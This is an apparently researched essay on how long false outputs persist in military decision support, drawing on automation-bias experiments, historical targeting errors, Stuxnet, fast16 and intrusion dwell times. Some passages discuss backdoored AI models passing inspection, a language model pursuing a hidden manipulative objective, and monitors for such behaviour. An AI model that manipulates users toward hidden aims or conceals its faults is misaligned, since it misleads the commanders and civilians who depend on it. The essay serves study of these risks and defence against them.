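In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their answer. The researchers described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

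They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

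The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely above chance. The gap remained after the adjustment, which included practice scores, but the study doesn't show what caused it. In the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and that this tendency was weaker among those who knew the most. In the West Point comparison, knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice.

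Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer. It seems to include rounds where the AI only confirmed the cadet's answer, since the cadets' results cover 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are sure of it, not because they distrust the machine.

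Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, which it ordinarily would be. It matters more for a compromised system, because a backdoored model that had passed inspection would also be described as extensively tested.

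The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), points towards aversion to advice from software. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system to judge proposed strikes. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, but notes that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without any evidence.

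The studies' results differ partly because participants faced different tasks. The cadets treated AI and human advice almost alike when identifying aircraft, which is a question of fact. Approving a strike also means accepting responsibility for deaths, which may make people want a human source. The Israeli result compares two sources of intelligence and doesn't show how often personnel caught false targets, and people can trust software less than an intelligence officer but still approve most of its mistakes.

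Extra caution about civilian casualties would also not help much against a fault that hides them. If a compromised system wrongly reports that a building is empty, the strike looks low-risk, and the Israeli personnel were less wary of the software in low-risk cases.

### What a short experiment leaves out

In all these studies, people worked with the advisor for minutes or hours, while a hidden fault might last for months. About half the advice in the West Point task was wrong, and users would soon abandon any fielded system with that error rate. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst who opens a finished target list has no earlier answer to compare it with, so automation bias could be worse in the field than the experiment suggests.

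*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined how automation's steady reliability affects attention. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

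After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose system varied. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures efficiently with either system. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues quote, found the same pattern across later research, with constantly accurate automation leading to more errors than automation whose accuracy varied.

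A system with a rare triggered fault would look constantly reliable, and its users would have other work to do. When 20 people do what once took more than 2,000, few of them have time to watch for mistakes. Known-answer tests, which mix cases with a known correct answer into real work, can check the software. The 1993 result suggests that including occasional planted errors might also keep users looking for mistakes, but the experiment lasted only two hours and can't show whether the effect would last through months of routine work.

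The pressure on users also changes over the course of a war. A former senior US military official told Defense One that a force begins to run through its prepared targets after about two weeks and then starts demanding new ones. Rejecting a doubtful target in the third week of a campaign leaves a gap in the next day's plan, while survey respondents can reject one without consequence. Long use could also help users notice bad advice, since people who work with a system every day learn what its normal output looks like, which survey respondents have no chance to do.

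### Explanations

The remedy designers propose most often is to have the software explain its recommendations. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, also led to more thoughtful evaluation. These effects are useful if the software is sound, but if it is compromised, less aversion makes people more willing to approve the strikes it recommends.

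Explanations can raise trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, review several experiments on this, including one in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. In five studies with 731 people, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem without help.

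By that test, a yellow box drawn around a vehicle is a good explanation, because an analyst can look at the image and see whether the box contains a vehicle. A paragraph stating that intercepted calls "support" the identification is a poor one, because the analyst would have to find the recordings, and perhaps a translator, to check it. The explanation may also be as false as the recommendation. When Jones and colleagues had a model defend a false answer, it made false statements in 94 percent of the conversations. Links to the original evidence are safer than a written justification, provided that users have time to open them and the evidence didn't pass through the same corrupted database.

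### Training and warnings

The West Point result only weakly supports training, because cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their courses, and nobody assigned the training at random. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did use random assignment. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried at set points to steer their choices, for example by favouring a brand or flattering them. Some participants received a briefing on such tactics beforehand. Others saw an animated dog on the screen that warned them whenever a separate model detected a tactic. Half of each of these two groups also had to write a response before they could continue. A control group had no help.

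| Help given | Result |
|---|---|
| None | People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations |
| Live warning | 53.7%, a significant reduction |
| Live warning with a required response | 63.0%, not significantly different from no help |
| Briefing beforehand, with or without a required response | No significant reduction |

Of these, the briefing is the most similar to the slide presentation on automation bias that a soldier might see before using a new system. It had no measurable effect, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer has worked better elsewhere. In the single-decision tasks that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. However, it failed in an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric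 patients.

A military staff could adopt that order of work without new software by having an analyst label an image before seeing the model's label. This would reduce the time the software saves, and with thousands of targets a day it might be practical only for a sample.

Participants who received live warnings followed less of the bad advice, but they didn't flag more messages than the others. All participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the manipulative ones. In a military system, such a warning would reduce the daily harm from a fault, but it wouldn't shorten the detection delay unless the monitor also alerted someone other than the user.

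### Tools that flag manipulation

A more detailed tool had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, highlighted the relevant words and named the objective the tactics might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the objective than those of people without the interface, and they rated the model as less reliable and less well-intentioned.

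Every advisor in that experiment was manipulative, so distrust was always the right response. The result can't show whether the interface would help people tell a bad advisor from a good one or only make them suspicious of both. That matters for a commander because algorithm aversion also does harm. Experiments on other monitoring tools, reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that a monitor's mistakes can turn people away from accurate information, and that people stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

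Presentation also affected which parts of the tool people used. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version and found that the interviewees read the short tags on individual messages but rarely opened a side panel listing every tactic detected so far, which they considered overwhelming. A targeting officer with a dozen windows open would be even less likely to open such a panel.

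Tools of this kind look for signs of manipulation, which may not predict its effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A tool that counts tactics could therefore rank an ineffective manipulator as more dangerous than an effective one. It could also miss a spurious target that involves no manipulative tactic, only a wrong grid reference in an otherwise ordinary table.

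## Case histories of military systems that gave false information

False information in ordinary-looking records led the US military to bomb an embassy in 1999 and, according to a preliminary military finding, a school in 2026. Those two cases and three older ones show how long false information has lasted in military organisations with trained staff and high stakes. The causes were a broken chip, a rounding error, a fear that influenced the evidence used to support it, and outdated records. None of the cases involved a subverted AI model, and only the most recent involved modern AI.

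### NORAD, June 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), based in Colorado, watches for missile attacks. In 1980 a communications computer carried its warnings to several command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The computer constantly sent messages to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

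Early on 3 June a chip in that computer failed, and 2s began to replace some of the zeros. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a Senate inquiry by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, describes what followed. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose satellites and radars showed no attack. Screens at different command posts also showed conflicting information. Within minutes the officers concluded that the warning was false.

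Finding the cause took longer. NORAD's engineers left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would return so they could trace it. It returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The engineers then traced the false numbers to a 46-cent chip. No part of the system had compared the outgoing messages with the data they were supposed to carry.

The officers caught the error quickly because it arose after the sensor data had been collected, so they could check the numbers by telephoning NORAD. If the fault had been in software that combined the sensor data for everyone, NORAD would have given them the same false numbers. The numbers were also alarming enough to make someone call, which nobody would have a reason to do if software reported 48 tanks instead of 40.

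Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that badly designed automation could make early-warning systems harder to understand, and that users might defer to it in a crisis. The officers of June 1980 did not. But the engineers faced a choice that would also arise with a triggered fault in an AI model. Replacing the equipment at once might have prevented them from learning what was wrong, so they kept it running and accepted the risk of another false alarm.

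### Patriot at Dhahran, February 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War the US Army used Patriot batteries, designed mainly to shoot down aircraft, against Iraq's Scud missiles. When a Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the software predicts where the missile will be a moment later and searches only a small region around that position, called the range gate. If nothing is there, the software treats the first detection as a false alarm.

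The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second from the moment the battery was switched on. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut them off to fit a 24-bit register. The stored number was therefore too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the error had grown to a third of a second:

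100 hours × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, calculated in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) how far this moved the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
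| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Scud would be outside the range gate. The prediction used the difference between two times, so the clock error would have done little harm if it had affected both in the same way. Robert Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that programmers had added a more accurate conversion in some parts of the code but not in others. This partial repair made the old error dangerous because the software was now subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

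Israeli forces also used Patriots and recorded data from theirs. On 11 February they told the Patriot project office that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders in Saudi Arabia had portable recorders too, but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The army finished correcting the software by 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users that very long run times could shift the gate. It did not specify how long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

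On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery there had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire. Restarting it would have taken about a minute and reset its clock to zero. The corrected software arrived the next day.

In this case someone had found the fault and its cause two weeks before the deaths, but the remedy did not reach the operators in time. The operators had little chance of noticing the fault themselves, because the system failed to show a real target rather than showing a false one they could question. Testers who restarted the system every few hours would have seen a small error at most.

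Users also had poor feedback on whether intercepts had succeeded. Ten days before the attack, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot's manufacturer that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. Anyone who believed that figure had little reason to look for a fault. In a second report in 1992, the General Accounting Office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. A Patriot with an accurate clock might therefore also have missed the Dhahran missile.

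### The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and ordered them to look for signs of it. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1993), by the historian Christopher Andrew and the former KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, reprints the orders sent to London. Officers there had to watch for lights in government offices at night and for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

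The KGB also built a computer model, sometimes called VRYAN. The main public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government declassified in 2015. The model weighed about 40,000 items of military, economic and political information and scored Soviet strength against a fixed US score of 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union reasonably safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

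Gordievsky, who was secretly working for British intelligence, wrote that his colleagues in London didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

These invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect may be. Suppose an officer under such orders files an alarming report 90 percent of the time when an attack is coming and 80 percent of the time when none is. One report should then multiply the odds of an attack by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If headquarters believes that officers file such reports only 10 percent of the time when no attack is coming, it multiplies the odds by nine. Starting from a chance of 1 in 1,000, three reports should raise the estimate only to about 0.14 percent, but headquarters would arrive at 42 percent, even if no one lied or made an arithmetical mistake.

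The KGB's model could not correct this. Horowitz and colleagues describe an older kind of AI that applies rules written by people and often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. The KGB's model had a similar weakness, since there had never been a nuclear attack against which anyone could check its weights. Every day without an attack was consistent both with there being no plan and with a plan to attack later.

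The officers who wrote the reports were best placed to notice the problem, but noticing it would have hurt their careers. East Germany had a better source in Rainer Rupp, a spy inside NATO headquarters, who later said he had reported that no attack was being prepared. The operation lost importance as relations with the West improved, not because of any single discovery. Yevgeny Primakov, the new head of foreign intelligence, reportedly cancelled it in November 1991, ten and a half years after it began.

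Historians disagree about how dangerous it was. The advisory board concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger during a NATO exercise in November 1983. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from Warsaw Pact archives that the crisis never happened. Either way, the reports that reached Moscow were poor evidence of an attack.

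A targeting staff could create the same loop without an attacker. If software marks a village as suspicious and commanders send more drones to watch it, the extra hours of video will contain more movements that look suspicious. The village's score then rises because of the extra surveillance, unless someone compares it with another village watched for as many hours.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999

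On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, a few hundred metres away.

The CIA had proposed the target, and its director, George Tenet, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. His officers had the arms agency's street address but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from the way buildings were numbered on parallel streets. This method, suited to navigating on foot, was unsuitable for aiming a bomb and led them to the wrong building. Staff then checked several military and intelligence databases for protected sites at that location, but all of them still listed the embassy at its old address, although it had moved to the site in 1996.

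This was a common-mode failure, as when a second AI model checks the first one's work against the same poisoned dataset. Agreement between databases is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Suppose each of three databases is wrong about 5 percent of buildings. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about the same building only once in 8,000 cases. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a number called the beta factor, β, which is the share of failures that affect every copy at once. With p as the error rate of each database,

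chance that all three are wrong ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³

If one error in five comes from a shared source, the result is about 1 percent, 80 times the figure for independent databases. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of databases, so adding a fourth or fifth database fed from the same source would barely reduce it.

The people involved in the review also relied on one another. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to a short New York Times account of the bombing (2026). The account quotes Tenet's admission that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

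Many people knew where the embassy was, including American diplomats who had been inside it. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and telephoned colleagues at the military headquarters in Italy before the raid, but it went ahead. The gap in the databases had lasted about three years. It ended almost immediately after the bombing because the victims were citizens of a major power whose government protested at once and rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident. People living in an ordinary house mistaken for a command post would have had no comparable way to correct the record.

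### The school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the death toll at 157 to 168. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian officials have given higher figures.

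The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the New York Times that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as a military target. The Reuters report *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites two sources who confirmed the use of old intelligence.

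Nobody has established exactly when the record became false. The newspaper reviewed satellite images showing that a fence separated the building from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's investigation found that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, according to a summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The record was therefore wrong for between 9 and 13 years.

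An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors had pointed out its problems in 2020.

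The military had other chances to catch the error besides the analyst's note. Three sources told CNN that the target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources told Cohen that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*). US procedure also includes a separate, optional check of the intelligence behind each target, but no public account establishes whether Central Command carried it out for Minab. According to Erfan's summary, the command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in that work reviewed the site.

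Belgrade and Minab need different remedies. In Belgrade the databases were too similar for comparison to reveal anything. The US government had the correct information about Minab, but no comparison included it. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would probably have prevented the Minab strike. But linked databases can also copy a false entry to one another, and after a few years nobody may know that five matching records came from one source. A link is safer if each entry records who observed the fact and when.

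### Whether AI played a part in Minab

People disagreed from the start about AI's role in the strike. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists the strike as "purportedly" AI-enabled, and its automatic classification names AI as the main cause. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined the possible role of AI models and other software, and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while planners would have chosen a fixed target like the base in Minab long in advance. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have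 revealed the school.

In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. According to Erfan, Bloomberg found that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with old intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected the Maven system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The newsletter's headline claim that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike is stronger than the finding Erfan reports.

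The two accounts mostly address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. People created the false record and left it uncorrected, and it became false before Maven was widely used for targeting. Bloomberg's finding concerns why nobody caught the error in 2026. If staff checked less because they believed the software was checking, AI contributed to the strike without itself producing any false information. That would be a form of automation bias that the experiments with users did not test. Participants in those experiments accepted bad advice, whereas these staff would have been relying on the system for a warning it may never have been designed to give. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view of the whole war from former officials, who said that the AI systems largely worked as programmed but people could not keep up.

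CNN reported that software warned that the intelligence was old and that commanders ignored the warnings, but Bloomberg's account suggests that staff were waiting for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while the staff were looking at another, but only the official inquiry could settle the question.

### What happened after the strike

The military had not published that inquiry by mid-October, and no published version is known from the weeks since. The officer in charge submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the head of Central Command described the work in May as "coming to an end". On 15 October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported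 a plan to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. The public's information about the causes therefore comes mainly from anonymous officials and from images.

The military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site, an official told the Associated Press in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within a week, the first two stages of damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts normally review all the intelligence about a strike. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered that review by early July, and Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from their interviews. One US official disputed the criticism and said that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

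This affects how long a fault lasts more than the question of blame does. Commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, and Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped them avoid similar mistakes. Staff who didn't know how the first error arose would have had trouble finding any other records with the same flaw. Analysts also had reason to be careful about reporting bad news. A year earlier, their agency's review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the president's claims of success, and its director later lost his job.

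By September, Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, as The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported. Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people missed. This could catch an error like the one at Minab, where one source contradicted another, but not one like the error at Belgrade, where all the sources agreed. Staff who trust the function may also check less themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the laws of war require the attacking force to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever software it uses.

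### How far these cases apply to a compromised AI system

In each of these cases, someone doubted the false information or knew the truth before it stopped circulating. In the Patriot, Belgrade and Minab cases, someone did so before anyone died, but what they knew or suspected didn't reach the people making the decision in a form they would act on. That problem doesn't depend on the cause of the fault, so it should also apply to a subverted model, where a monitor could detect a backdoor but send its alarm to a tool that commanders never open.

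How long these faults lasted is a less reliable guide to how long false outputs from a compromised AI system would persist. Nobody wanted these faults to continue, whereas an attacker would try to suppress evidence of the fault. Stuxnet, for example, showed Iranian engineers normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. Unlike an old map, a model can also produce new false outputs every day and adapt them to the situation. But a model that keeps making recommendations leaves more evidence than a single wrong entry that nobody looks at for ten years.

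The cases are also a biased sample. Most are well known because they ended in deaths or a nuclear alert, and investigators then traced the cause. Such histories omit false records that led to a strike on an empty field or on people whose deaths nobody investigated, and some of the systems that produced those records may still be in use with the same faults.

| Case | What was false | From the start until someone doubted it | From then until it ended | What ended it |
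|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1980 | Number of incoming missiles | Minutes | At least 3 days | Engineers traced the faulty chip |
| Patriot, 1991 | Predicted position of a missile | Unknown | 15 days | Corrected software reached Dhahran |
| RYaN, 1981–1991 | Signs of a planned nuclear attack | Unknown, but early in the operation | Most of 10.5 years | Better relations, then formal cancellation |
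| Belgrade, 1999 | Location of the Chinese embassy | About 3 years | Days | The bombing |
| Minab, 2026 | Status of a school building | 2 to 6 years | About 7 years | The strike |

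## How long faults lasted in live networks and AI services

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of sabotage in which software showed operators false normal readings. The plant spun uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges whose rotors broke easily, and Iran had built a protection system to cope with the breakages. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others. If the gas pressure in the remaining centrifuges then rose too high, another valve let some gas out.

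*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) and *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) reconstruct the earliest known version of Stuxnet from its code. It infected the industrial controllers that ran the valves and placed itself between the sensors and the plant's control program. It waited about 30 days, until the plant was running steadily. Next it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop to the control program, the control room screens and any automatic alarms. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and it probably falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut. The pressure could rise for up to two hours before the worm ended the attack and began waiting again.

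Langner argues that the attackers limited the damage on purpose. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the engineers would have investigated and found the cause fairly easily. Rotors that wore out early looked like the trouble Iran already had. Centrifuges that had been cut off showed on the screen as grey dots, which were so common that they appear in official press photographs from 2008. In terms of detection theory, the attackers made a small change to a failure rate that was already high.

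In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, which sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, but Langner found that it only suspended the control program, so any screen showing rotor speed would have stayed at the last normal value. The worm could not hide the noise, and Langner thinks that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

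### How long Stuxnet ran

The attackers behind Stuxnet registered their first control server in November 2005. In November 2007 someone submitted a copy of the early version to a public malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Symantec dates Stuxnet's discovery to July 2010, two years and eight months later. Nobody has published when the worm first reached the controllers at Natanz or how many of them it infected. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years, but he concedes that the plant's recorded problems in 2009 could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues call the early version's success unclear.

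The discovery came from outside the plant. The 2009 version could copy itself between computers, using unpublished flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, and contractors' laptops carried it to other companies. An antivirus firm in Belarus found it, and the malware's unusual tools attracted the whole industry's attention. Langner thinks the earlier version might never have been found without this more conspicuous one. The 32-month figure therefore depends on a risk the attackers chose to take, and a more cautious attacker could have stayed hidden longer.

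The fault went undetected for nearly all the time it lasted. Once engineers knew what to look for, they could search for one file name to tell whether a computer used to program the controllers was infected.

### Sabotaged simulations

An older sabotage program, fast16, built in 2005, is closer to an attack on decision support because it falsified calculations that people used to make judgements. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), published in April, was the first analysis of it. A few weeks later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified the program's targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

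fast16 left almost all simulations alone. It acted only when a simulation involved high explosives and a material denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it, as in a nuclear weapon. It then reduced the pressure in the results, gradually enough to look natural. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes the intended effect: engineers would conclude that the pressure in the uranium core was too low. The report considers Iran the likely target. This was a triggered fault, and the trigger was the victim's own most important work.

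An engineer who doubted a result could have exposed the fault by repeating the calculation on another computer, so fast16's designers made it spread to other machines on the same network, which would then give the same wrong answer. A common-mode failure also misled the reviewers at Belgrade, but that one was accidental.

Symantec found one hint that users noticed something wrong. The program contains separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added those for one older version after those for a newer one. The users may have distrusted the newer version and gone back to the older one, and the attackers may then have targeted that version too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this explanation is right, the fault returned because the users had replaced the software without finding the cause.

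Fast16 was built in mid-2005 and wasn't publicly discovered for almost 21 years, much longer than it can have been useful. Its main component doesn't run on Windows 7 or later, and nobody has shown how long the program was active in any laboratory. Someone uploaded a copy to a malware-scanning service almost ten years before the analysis, but nearly every antivirus product still classified it as harmless.

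### How long intruders stay in networks

Security companies measure dwell time, the time from an intruder's first access until someone detects the intrusion. It differs from fault duration because most intruders steal information or demand money and leave the system's outputs correct. Dwell time indicates how long an intruder could have prepared or carried out tampering.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the most recent figures, from break-ins the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days overall, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access through network equipment, averaged 393 days. Mandiant sells security services, and its cases come from organisations that called it in, so they aren't a random sample of networks.

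The median dwell time of 14 days is a poor guide to how long a patient state attacker would go undetected, partly because many criminals reveal themselves. Ransomware attackers, who lock up data and demand payment, told the victim about the break-in in 44 percent of cases. Their dwell time is short because they want to be paid, but an intruder who wants a targeting system to keep giving bad advice has no reason to reveal the break-in.

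A median is also insensitive to the longest cases. Suppose five intrusions last 2, 5, 14, 122 and 393 days. The median is 14 days and the mean is 107. If the longest had lasted ten years, the median would still be 14.

Mandiant can count only the intrusions that someone found, so its figures may omit the most successful ones. The starting date of a known intrusion can also be uncertain. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that many organisations keep records of network activity for only 90 days. When an intrusion has lasted more than a year, those records can't show how it began or everything the intruder did. An armed force in that position might be able to remove the intruder but not tell which of the past year's recommendations to distrust.

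Two of the long cases were state operations. Russian intelligence entered the network of the American software company SolarWinds in September 2019, according to the company's investigation, and from March 2020 customers received updates containing a backdoor. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation that December while investigating a theft of its own tools. That was nearly nine months after the first of these updates and 15 months after the break-in. In February 2024 the United States and its allies warned that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, so there was little unusual software to find.

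The SolarWinds case is the closer parallel to a compromised AI supplier. Customers installed the program themselves because it came in a genuine, digitally signed update. The discovery also fits a wider pattern. In 48 percent of Mandiant's cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider or from the attacker. Military networks have fewer outsiders who could notice an intrusion.

### Claude in August and September 2025

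AI companies have published much more exact timelines of accidental faults in their services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in the summer of 2025. All three were in the software and servers that run the models, and the models themselves had not changed.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts. Some users soon complained, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally made the error more frequent. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of the model's requests. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change.

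By then two more faults had begun, on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into computer code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic had worked around a similar problem in December 2024. In August it rewrote the code, believed it had removed the cause, and took out the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding, much as a partial repair had exposed an old error in the Patriot missile's clock.

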